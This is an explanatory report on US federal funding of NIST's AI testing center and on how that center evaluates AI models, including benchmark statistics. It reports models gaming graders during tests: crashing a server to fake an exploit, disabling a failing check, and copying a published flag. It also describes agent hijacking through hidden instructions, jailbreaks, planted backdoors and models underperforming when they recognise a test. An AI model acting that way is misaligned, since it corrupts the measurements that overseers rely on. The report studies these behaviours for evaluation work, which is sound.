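# Federal funding for US government laboratories to research AI safety and measurement

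## Federal laboratories, appropriations and the government's AI testing center

The United States government pays some of its own laboratories to study what AI systems can do and how they might cause harm. The sums are small by federal standards, and most of the funding and debate concern one center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The center tests advanced AI models and has had three names since 2023. People who want the government to do more of this work disagree about whether to enlarge the center or fund other institutions, such as the Energy Department's national laboratories.

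Officials and researchers often lump several kinds of work together as "safety". AI safety research is the study of how AI systems can do damage and how to prevent it. One example is learning how to find a backdoor, a hidden behavior that someone has planted in a model, without knowing the phrase or date that triggers it.

In April 2026 the Commerce center ran an evaluation, or structured test, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), according to NIST.

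Measurement science is the study of whether such a test can be trusted. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample from a larger set, the score of 80 percent has a standard error of about 4 points, the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100, so a model that scored 84 percent may be no better. If the questions were chosen for convenience, even that standard error is little guide to how the model would do on others. NIST argues in its publication AI 800-3 that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model to analyze their results, which at least makes such assumptions visible.

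### Who runs a federal laboratory

NIST has worked on measurement since Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. According to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, its staff keep the national standards of measurement, give others the means to measure in agreement with them, and make sure the national standards match those of other countries. They also supply more than 1,300 reference materials, samples of known composition that other laboratories use to check their instruments. NIST publishes methods and helps industry write voluntary standards, but it is not a regulator and has no general power to keep a product off the market.

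NIST employs about 3,400 people, mainly in Gaithersburg, Maryland, and Boulder, Colorado. The president appoints its director, and the Senate confirmed the current one, the mechanical engineer Arvind Raman, in May 2026. NIST is a government-run laboratory, meaning that the government owns the buildings, employs the core staff and manages their work.

The Energy Department, by contrast, uses contractors to run 16 of its 17 national laboratories. The laboratories include Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Oak Ridge, and several grew out of the project to build the atomic bomb. The government owns the sites and equipment, but the contractors hire the staff and manage daily operations. Oak Ridge's contractor, for instance, is a partnership between the University of Tennessee and Battelle, a nonprofit research organization. Federal employees run the remaining laboratory, the National Energy Technology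 Laboratory.

These laboratories own some of the fastest computers in the world, which is one reason they come up in discussions of AI. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a program to build an AI platform for science from federal data and computing. Energy Secretary Chris Wright promised at the time that it would "unleash the full power of our national laboratories", CIO Dive reported.

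The 16 contractor-run sites are all federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), a legal category that also includes other sites. A university, nonprofit or company runs an FFRDC for a sponsoring agency under a renewable long-term agreement, usually for up to five years at a time. Federal rules let an agency set one up when it has a lasting research need that neither its own staff nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. The contractor gets steady work and unusual access to government information, sometimes including other companies' secrets. In exchange, it must avoid conflicts of interest and may not use its position to compete with private firms. FFRDCs range from large sites with reactors and supercomputers to office buildings staffed mostly by analysts. In 2014, NIST chose MITRE, a nonprofit, to run one for cybersecurity.

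The choice between the two arrangements determines who employs an AI laboratory's researchers. At NIST, federal rules govern hiring and pay, and every manager ultimately answers to a political appointee. At a contractor-run laboratory, the agency sets the mission and funds the work, while the contractor recruits staff on its own terms and manages them. This gives the staff some distance from the agency but not independence, because the agency can change the work it requests or replace the contractor. The contractor's staff also cannot make decisions that the law reserves for government officials, such as setting policy. Both kinds of laboratory depend on Congress for most of their money.

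### From a request to a spending plan

NIST sought about $28 million, by its own count, for the Commerce center in fiscal year 2027 (October 1, 2026, to September 30, 2027). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of June 2026 slides by the agency's directors for budget and for policy, describes the route the money would take.

NIST sends its budget request to the Commerce Department, which adjusts it to fit the secretary's priorities. The Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, then adjusts it to fit the president's priorities. The result goes into the President's budget, a proposal for the whole government. The 2027 proposal reached Congress in April 2026, and by June, while Congress was still working on 2027 funding, the administration was preparing the 2028 request. An agency therefore has to estimate its needs well over a year ahead, which is difficult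 when the models it tests may be only weeks old.

Congress can ignore the proposal, and often does. It makes its own decisions through authorizations and appropriations. An authorization is a law that creates or continues a program and may cap its funding, but provides no money. An appropriation is a law that provides money an agency may spend, normally for one fiscal year. A program can therefore be authorized but receive no new money. This could have happened to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers, unrelated to AI, that help smaller manufacturers. Congress created it in a 1988 trade law, and the 2027 budget proposed cutting its funding from $175 million to nothing, which would have left its authorization in place. House appropriators restored the full $175 million, according to figures from Gates and Szakal.

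An agency can also start an activity under its existing general powers, as Commerce did with its AI center, and Congress can then fund it.

An appropriations committee in each chamber of Congress writes the spending bills. NIST's money is in the bill for Commerce, Justice and Science, and the national laboratories' money is mostly in a separate bill for Energy and Water. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science* (2026), a draft from November 12, opens by providing sums "out of any money in the Treasury not otherwise appropriated", the formula that makes a bill an appropriation. It then gives a figure for each account, sometimes with conditions. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce agency, would get $590 million, of which it could keep $102 million available until September 2028, and it would have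 to spend "not less than" $16.4 million on enforcing certain trade duties against China. Without a required minimum like that, officials have more room to move money within an account.

The center has no account of its own. Its money comes from the largest of NIST's three accounts, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, for which the President requested $729.2 million. Congress uses the explanatory statement that accompanies the bill to tell agencies how to divide such sums. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the bill's regular spending at $81.06 billion. At the level NIST requested, the center would account for about 35 cents of every $1,000 of that spending.

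An explanatory statement is not a statute, but agencies rarely defy one because the committees that wrote it will also write next year's. Congress usually strengthens the statement by adding a clause to the act. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), a package for other agencies, the statement is to guide the allocation of funds "as if it were a joint explanatory statement of a committee of conference". Congress now often negotiates informally instead of using a conference committee, the formal body in which the two chambers settle their differences. The clause gives the informally negotiated statement the same standing as one from a conference committee.

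NIST's research account grew by nearly half, from $857.2 million in fiscal year 2025 to $1,249.2 million in 2026. But the statement shows that $405.3 million of the 2026 total was for projects that individual members of Congress had requested, and that money for NIST's laboratory programs fell by about $13 million.

After both chambers pass the same text, the president signs it, often late. Trump signed the 2026 act, which covered the Commerce and Energy Departments, on January 23, 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). By then the fiscal year was almost four months old. To cover such gaps, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps agencies at the previous year's funding. For 2027 it did so unusually early. The House gave final approval on September 1, 2026, to a resolution that runs through December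 11, according to Smith's *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President* (2026). That resolution was still in force as of December 5, 2026. Under it, NIST can keep spending at about last year's rate, but the increase it wanted for the center would have to come from a full-year act.

Researchers do not get the money as soon as an appropriations act is signed. The agency first draws up a spending plan, which the executive branch then reviews, according to Gates and Szakal. The budget office also releases the money in portions over the year. If the act is late and the review is slow, a small center that wants to hire can lose much of the year in which it is supposed to spend the money.

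### One center, three names

The center dates from the autumn of 2023. On October 30 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". Within days the Commerce Department announced a US AI Safety Institute at NIST, while Britain was hosting the first international AI Safety Summit and founding its own institute. The American institute's job was to develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, and to give researchers places to test them. Elizabeth Kelly, who had advised Biden on economic policy, took charge in February 2024. That month the institute also brought more than 200 organizations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, into a consortium.

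When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's AI order. The institute remained in place, though the new administration dropped plans for its staff to attend an AI summit in Paris that February. On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

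The new mandate had six parts, largely the same as those on the center's current web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center is to be industry's main government contact for testing commercial systems. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It compares American systems with those of adversaries and checks the adversaries' systems for backdoors and foreign influence. It works with the rest of NIST on guidelines and voluntary standards, and with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on test methods. Abroad, it is to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

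The word "safety" does not appear in those six tasks, but testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is the same work under either of the center's names. The emphasis did shift from a broader idea of harm toward security threats and competition with China. The agreements are voluntary, as they were before the name change, so the center has no power under its mandate to compel a company to hand over a model.

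In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the center work with developers to evaluate frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) for national security risks. It also recommended that the center examine adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's talking points, and bring federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to share what they had learned about evaluation. The plan provided no funding, but the administration later used it to justify its 2027 budget request. According to the House Science Committee, the request tied the center's proposed expansion to the plan and included work on "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values".

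The third name came from an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies must use it in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt. The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress.

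In the meantime SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI. This is a trap for anyone who knows the research literature, where "superintelligence" normally means a system far more capable than any human being. In federal usage the term also covers quite modest software. (At NIST there is a further complication, since its scientists have long used SI for the International System of Units.)

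By October 2026 the center had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's website uses both the old and new terms. A draft on "SI-Driven Uplift", which concerns how much a model adds to what people can do without it, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. Other documents still have "Artificial Intelligence" in their titles, and the center's own page has an assessment of a Chinese model under the name CAISI. Budget papers from before the order also use that name, so tracing the center's funding means searching for all three names. The center remains part of NIST, though Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan to move three of its senior officials. By November its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

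## What the laboratories do: testing AI models and making the tests reliable

A government evaluation starts with a concern, such as that a model could help an amateur break into a company's network, and ends with a score and a statement of how far to trust it. In January 2026 the Commerce center published a draft of a voluntary guide to the steps between the two, NIST AI 800-2. The announcement, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government AI institutes, published its own guide, which covers running tests in more detail, including how to debug them. Both guides cover only automated tests, in which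 software does the grading.

### From a worry to a score

The center's mandate largely determines which risks it tests for. Other agencies have to help write the tests for subjects that require secret or specialized knowledge, such as nuclear weapons.

Next, testing requires tasks that a model can pass only if it has the ability in question. For hacking, the center built a benchmark called CTF-Archive (CTF stands for "capture the flag") from 285 difficult puzzles on a platform developed by Arizona State University. In each puzzle, the model must break into software or search files to find a secret string, the flag, and submit it. Grading is easy because the string is either right or wrong.

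ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to professional work. It uses 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Sixteen checks record how far it gets, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choosing.

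The center downloads open-weight Chinese models from the website Hugging Face and runs them on its own cloud servers. It uses closed American models through online services. When testing ability, it uses versions of these closed models with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. Before relying on its installation of a downloaded model, the center repeats one or two tests for which the developer has published results. A large mismatch would suggest a problem with the installation.

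A model by itself only produces text. To hack anything, it needs a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. The center uses a standard scaffold from Inspect, a testing toolkit, and limits how much each model can read and write. The limit for CTF-Archive is one million "weighted tokens". Tokens are the word fragments that models process. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads adds 0.23, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds another 0.02. For example, an attempt that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 10 million, of which 1 million are new, uses 830,000 weighted tokens.

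A fixed budget makes models comparable, but it may not show the most a determined user could get from them. IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a larger center, argues that finding a model's full ability requires experimenting with different scaffolds, because performance increasingly depends on them.

Grading is automatic where possible. Software can compare a flag with the right answer or run hidden tests on a program the model has written. For free-text answers, the center often uses another AI model as the grader, which adds the grader's mistakes to the measurement.

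A model can get a passing grade without doing the task. Evaluators look for this in the transcript, the full log of what the model wrote and did. In 2025 the center built a tool that uses AI models to search its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for the center, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and what it checks.

In November 2025, CAISI described some of the cases the tool had found. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to use a known software flaw to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it kept sending the server random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding, so it recorded a success. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was asked to repair a program in which an internal check kept failing, and it disabled the check. GPT-5 found a published solution to a hacking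 puzzle and copied the flag from it.

Successful cheating was rare on most benchmarks. Hamin and Edelman found each type of it in 0.3 percent or less of transcripts on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and on SWE-bench Verified, where models try to fix real bugs. The rate was 4.8 percent on the center's private version of CVE-Bench, where models attack known vulnerabilities. These figures are all lower bounds. The CVE-Bench figure came from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them, so a few badly built tasks can distort the results of a small benchmark. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones on every benchmark.

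In response, the center now runs coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it lets models install software but visit only approved sites, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. It also rewrote its instructions to models. An old CVE-Bench prompt warned models that they would "fail the interview" if they looked up existing attacks. The new one states what they may look up and what counts as a failure. The center found that transcript review worked best when it started with AI reviewers that flagged too much, gave them the intended solution, combined the verdicts of several, and had people check the results.

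Transcripts also show errors that can make a model look weaker than it is, such as refusals and faulty tools. The UK AI Security Institute, the center's British counterpart, found both when it reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*.

The last step is to report the result, though not necessarily to the public. In June 2026, after reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wrote to the White House asking it to let the center continue (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Assessments of two Chinese models came out in July.

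### Three Chinese models

CAISI began publishing comparisons of Chinese and American models in September 2025, when it reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost and security. In November it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the center tested in April 2026, was better still. DeepSeek's own figures put it about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) put it about level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests.

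The center used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to them in advance, so it could not drop the ones on which V4 did well. Two used material that their makers had not made public. On those two, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by more than 30 points, scoring 46 percent to 79 on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 44 to 78 on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The gap was 6 points on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, and at most 3 on three public mathematics benchmarks.

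If V4's training data included the public questions or very similar ones, that would explain the pattern, but other explanations are possible. Both models scored close to 100 percent in mathematics, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 also did badly on one public test, CTF-Archive, scoring 32 percent to GPT-5.5's 71 percent (the center estimated V4's score from a subset of the tasks).

To turn these results into a single number, the center borrows item response theory from the study of human exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

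p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)),

which is one half when ability equals difficulty and approaches 1 as ability pulls ahead. The center fits all the abilities and difficulties at once, here from 35 models and 16 benchmarks, and rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 came out at 800, give or take 28, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A gap of 460 points makes the odds about 14 times as good, so on a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time. Comparing the Chinese scores with the dates at which American models reached the same level gives the lag of about eight months.

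The lag is a useful summary, but it depends on judgment calls. The method gives each model a single ability score across all subjects, and the center weighted the five areas equally. The gap between V4 and GPT-5.5 is very small in mathematics but wide in hacking, so its size depends on which subjects a user cares about.

Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. In *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI called it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Overall it resembled OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but in hacking it was closer to Opus 4.6, from February 2026. By those release dates, it was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. The table gives some of the scores in percent, with standard errors.

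| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | no score | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 65.6 ± 2.8 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
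| GPQA-Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 92.9 ± 1.8 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |

The center also tested how GLM-5.2 handled attacks and dangerous requests. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document for an AI assistant to read and obey. The center tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2 in a simulated office, and none worked. It then searched for new attacks with an automated system. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist these longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. That comparison is limited because it covered one malicious task and one delivery method, with five runs.

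GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, even when they were combined with public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. It refused none of 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a bad purpose. The refusals seem to depend more on how a request sounds than on what the model is helping to build. They also offer little protection once someone has downloaded the model, because a user with the weights can alter them to remove the refusals.

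A week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, the center and its British counterpart published a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a few hacking tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run its own code in V8, while the best models did so on about 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

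The two institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full takeover requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. One attempt completed all 32 steps. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely; the 95 percent confidence interval runs from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. But the one success shows that the model can take over a small, weakly defended network without human help once it is inside. Success on a well-run network would be harder, because the simulation has a deliberate path through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms.

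Such findings become outdated quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on August 14, less than nine weeks after GLM-5.2, and NIST has since posted an item on the newer model too.

### When two scores differ

On CTF-Archive, Opus 4.8 scored 9 points higher than GLM-5.2, which is decent evidence of a real difference between the two models. GPT-5.5 scored 5 points higher than Mythos Preview, but that gap is not decent evidence of a real difference.

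GLM-5.2's 39.3 percent comes to 112 of the 285 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of similar puzzles, the standard error is

√(0.393 × 0.607 / 285) = 0.029,

or 2.9 points, which matches the center's figure. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so from 33.6 to 45.0 percent. (If many evaluators drew fresh samples of tasks and did this sum, about 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.) For Opus 4.8, with 138 tasks, the interval runs from 42.6 to 54.2.

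Opus 4.8 is probably better at these puzzles, though perhaps only slightly. Overlap between the two intervals doesn't establish a tie, because the comparison depends on the interval for the difference. The 9.1-point gap has a standard error of √(2.89² + 2.96²), or 4.1 points, so its interval runs from 1.0 to 17.2.

GPT-5.5 solved 201 tasks and Mythos Preview solved 187, a gap of 4.9 percentage points with a standard error of 3.9. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 12.6 points and includes zero, so on this calculation the difference between the two models is not statistically significant. The same gap would be significant on a test with about 690 tasks, more than twice as many as this one has.

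Because both models attempted the same 285 tasks, an evaluator can compare them more precisely by looking only at the tasks on which they disagreed. Suppose they disagreed on only 40, with GPT-5.5 alone solving 27 and Mythos Preview alone solving 13. GPT-5.5's lead is still 14 tasks, or 4.9 points, but the margin of error falls from 7.6 points to 4.3, so the lead now exceeds it. If they disagreed on 100 tasks, 57 to 43, the margin would be 6.9 points and the lead would again fall within it. Readers cannot tell which case applies from averages alone, which is a good reason to publish results task by task.

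All of this treats the tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar tasks. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of the agency's publication AI 800-3, points out that evaluators often don't state this assumption. "Benchmark accuracy" is how well a model does on the questions in the test. "Generalized accuracy" is how well it would do on the larger set of similar questions. The best estimate of both may be the same percentage, but the uncertainty differs.

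Two models can each average 50 percent on 100 questions in different ways. A steady model always solves the same 50 and fails the rest, while an erratic model has an even chance on every question. The steady model's benchmark accuracy is exactly 50 percent, with no standard error. Its generalized accuracy still has a standard error of 5 points because it might score differently on another 100 questions, and repeating the same ones does not reduce that error. For the erratic model, asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the standard error of both kinds of accuracy from 5 points to 1.6.

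NIST found a milder version of this contrast in real data. A group of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two tests, one of word problems about small tables and the other of judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, the models were more consistent on any one question, but their scores varied more from question to question.

The distinction affects how to read the ExploitBench scores above, which have standard errors of only about 1 point. The benchmark has 41 vulnerabilities. If a model's score typically varied by 20 points from one vulnerability to the next, the standard error for vulnerabilities of this kind in general would be 20/√41, or about 3 points. The 1-point figure may be right for these 41, but it seems too small for any broader claim about writing attacks, especially as all 41 are in the same piece of software.

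To estimate generalized accuracy, NIST recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, a family of regressions common in other fields but not among AI evaluators. These regressions estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together, much as the center does for its rankings. When NIST tried them on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks, they gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages, but they required more assumptions. NIST also used them to examine the questions in GPQA-Diamond. The chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for the models. Either people and models struggle with different things, or some of the labels are wrong.

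The uncertainty of a combined score is harder to work out. In a report on ARIA 0.1, a pilot evaluation that brought together several kinds of data, NIST described carrying the uncertainty through to the final result as work in progress.

### What the margin of error leaves out

A confidence interval accounts for random variation from sampling, but neither it nor a larger sample can correct for a test that measures the wrong thing. A test's validity is whether its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. For example, a crashed server was not evidence that GPT-4o could exploit the flaw in question. The center's own biology test for safeguards records whether a model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct, so a useless answer can count the same as a dangerous one.

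Scores also depend on how the tests are set up. The center ran its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2 with a short prompt that Z.ai recommends, asking for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5 to 10 percent lower, a larger difference than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American model on any of the three mathematics benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the center tends to get lower scores than other evaluators, probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent on ExploitBench in the center's own assessment and 24 percent in the joint British-American one two weeks later, a difference that neither document explains.

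No test setup is neutral. Using the same prompt and scaffold for every model may lower the scores of models they suit poorly, while using the best setup for each model makes the result depend on how hard the evaluators searched for it. Evaluators can publish the details, as the center does for its prompts and budgets, so that others can repeat the test.

A model may also respond differently because a situation looks like a test. It might refuse requests in a test of its safeguards that it would fulfill for an ordinary user, or perform below its ability in a test of dangerous abilities. Repeating the test would not expose either problem, because the same cues would be present each time.

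The cues that a task is a test are often obvious. The old CVE-Bench prompt told models that someone was monitoring them. In the transcript where GPT-5 copied a flag from the web, it searched the page for "HTB", the start of the flag's format, so it was clearly treating the task as a puzzle with a known kind of answer. This shows how far some test tasks are from ordinary use, though not that the model recognized a safety test or would have behaved differently elsewhere. Evaluators can make the setting more realistic and search transcripts for remarks about being in a test, but they would still miss a model that recognized the test without writing so.

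### Keeping the questions secret

Contamination, in which the answers to a test reach the model's training data, is easier to prevent, because an evaluator can withhold the questions. In July 2026 NIST started a platform that offers this as a service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, rather than the Commerce center, runs it. In its plan for the platform, NIST (2026) invites two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a dataset that nobody else can access and a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. Model providers submit models and learn how they compare with others on the same hidden data. NIST scores the models and will publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty.

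NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of fully automated tests, secure enough for government data that is sensitive but not classified. It started with three tests and results from one model. The initial tests involve analyzing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. They measure usefulness more than danger. The plan has four phases of growth but gives no dates for them, because they depend on capacity and the number of participants. The more lasting contribution may be a way to test models on data their developers never see.

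Outsiders cannot check a benchmark's questions for mistakes if the questions are secret. The center's work on cheating suggests releasing a representative part of a benchmark and keeping the rest secret as a compromise. Secrecy also protects a benchmark somewhat less when a developer can submit one version of a model after another and learn from the scores which changes help.

The center's own recent work with withheld questions is DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that the company Scale AI published on October 28, 2026. It was the first product of a February 2025 agreement between the center and Scale AI, and the government chose chemistry as the subject. Experts with doctorates reviewed the 600 questions, which cover matters such as designing molecules and synthesis procedures. DualChem uses realistic questions whose answers could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks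 mostly used plainly harmful requests, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) explained.

Scale tested about 30 leading models on the benchmark. They got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67 percent. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is close to 4 points, so the order of the leading models may mean little. Models often disagreed with the experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even the questions they flagged as open to misuse. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that the team had expected models to refuse more when the risk was high and the benefit low, but the team found no such pattern.

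Scale is reporting on its own product and would like to build more such tests for the government. It wants to know how much a model helps a novice, and the model's accuracy on questions is only indirect evidence of that. A direct test would give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without, and compare their results. Such tests take longer and cost more, and the center's guide to them was still a draft in December 2026.

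### Research without a ready supplier

Companies and universities already produce plenty of tests of general ability, and IFP's plan for an expanded center assigns few staff to them. Other work has no established method that the center could buy. IFP calls building tests for backdoors and for robustness to attack "an open research problem".

Backdoors are difficult to detect because there are too many possible triggers to try at random. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token phrases. Setting off a backdoor proves that it exists, but even many clean results can't rule one out, because testers may not have tried the right phrase. Agencies therefore need more than a benchmark score to determine whether a Chinese model is safe to use in critical infrastructure.

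Robustness has a similar asymmetry. GLM-5.2 resisted all 31 known attacks, but that is little evidence that it would resist a new one, which an attacker may write specifically for that model. The center therefore built an automated search for new attacks. It measures how the success rate rises as the search continues, which is closer to measuring how much effort a break-in takes. The center has also studied competitions in which people try to break models, which CAISI described as a way to assess how secure current systems are. The results of both methods depend on the attackers' skill, so the attacks have to keep improving as the models improve.

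Testing safeguards requires different expertise. An evaluator needs to know how to make a weapon to judge whether a reply would really help someone make one, and the government has the specialists and secure places for them to work. The tests must also catch unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, since a model that refused every chemistry question would be safe but useless to chemists. DualChem's ambiguous questions test for both mistakes better than a list of malicious requests does, but they don't show how much damage a given answer could do.

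Interpretability research, which tries to understand a model by studying its internal computations, could in principle help with several of these problems. A backdoor, or a model's recognition that it is being tested, might leave traces in those computations even when nothing shows in the output. IFP recommends that the center work with leading researchers in interpretability, among other fields. The center's three evaluations from 2026 did not use interpretability and relied on what the models wrote and did.

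The center has the Chinese models' weights on its own servers, so it can examine them as closely as its methods allow. It tested the American models through online services, which ordinarily show only a model's output, so it would need more cooperation from the companies to examine those models' internals. IFP thinks the center could put many more people to work on backdoors and robustness before returns diminished, but it kept its staffing estimate low because it thinks much of the research can happen outside government.

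## Why pay government laboratories rather than rely on companies, nonprofits and universities

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should pay for a government laboratory if much of the research can happen outside government. The usual arguments concern secrecy, independence and the economics of information. Some of these support government funding for the research more than they support having government employees do it.

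### The case for a public laboratory

AI developers know far more about their models than the government does. IFP argues that competition leads them to keep much of this knowledge secret, and that the rest circulates among experts without reaching government agencies. Officials get few briefings, and those tend to be general and sanitized. IFP thinks nobody in government has the staff to determine, for example, whether AI systems already running on secure government networks have flaws that an attacker could exploit.

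Test results are also close to a public good, because any number of people can use a published result and the tester cannot easily charge them all. Suppose a test of whether an AI assistant resists hijacking costs $1 million and would save each of 200 hospitals $20,000. The test is worth $4 million to the hospitals together, but no single hospital would pay for it, and each has a reason to wait for the others to pay. Software can be a public good too. Britain's AI Security Institute built Inspect, the toolkit that the Commerce center uses, and gives it away.

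This is a reason for the public to pay for tests, but the government could just as well pay a university or a nonprofit to run them. It also applies only to published results.

A better reason to use government laboratories is that some weapons tests require classified knowledge. The Commerce center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, set up a task force with experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than 10 agencies were taking part, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. But contractors with security clearances also handle such secrets, notably at the Energy Department laboratories, so the need for classified knowledge is not a reason to choose the Commerce center in particular.

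Another reason is independence. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants to sell it, and its own safety tests can hinder that. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister who created the British institute, said "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework" in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 25 other organizations urged House appropriators to give more money for AI to NIST, which they called "trusted and impartial". The signers included the software company Workday and a software industry association.

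Governments have interests of their own, though. In 2025, the Department of Commerce directed the center to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". This is awkward because the center also ranks American models against Chinese ones.

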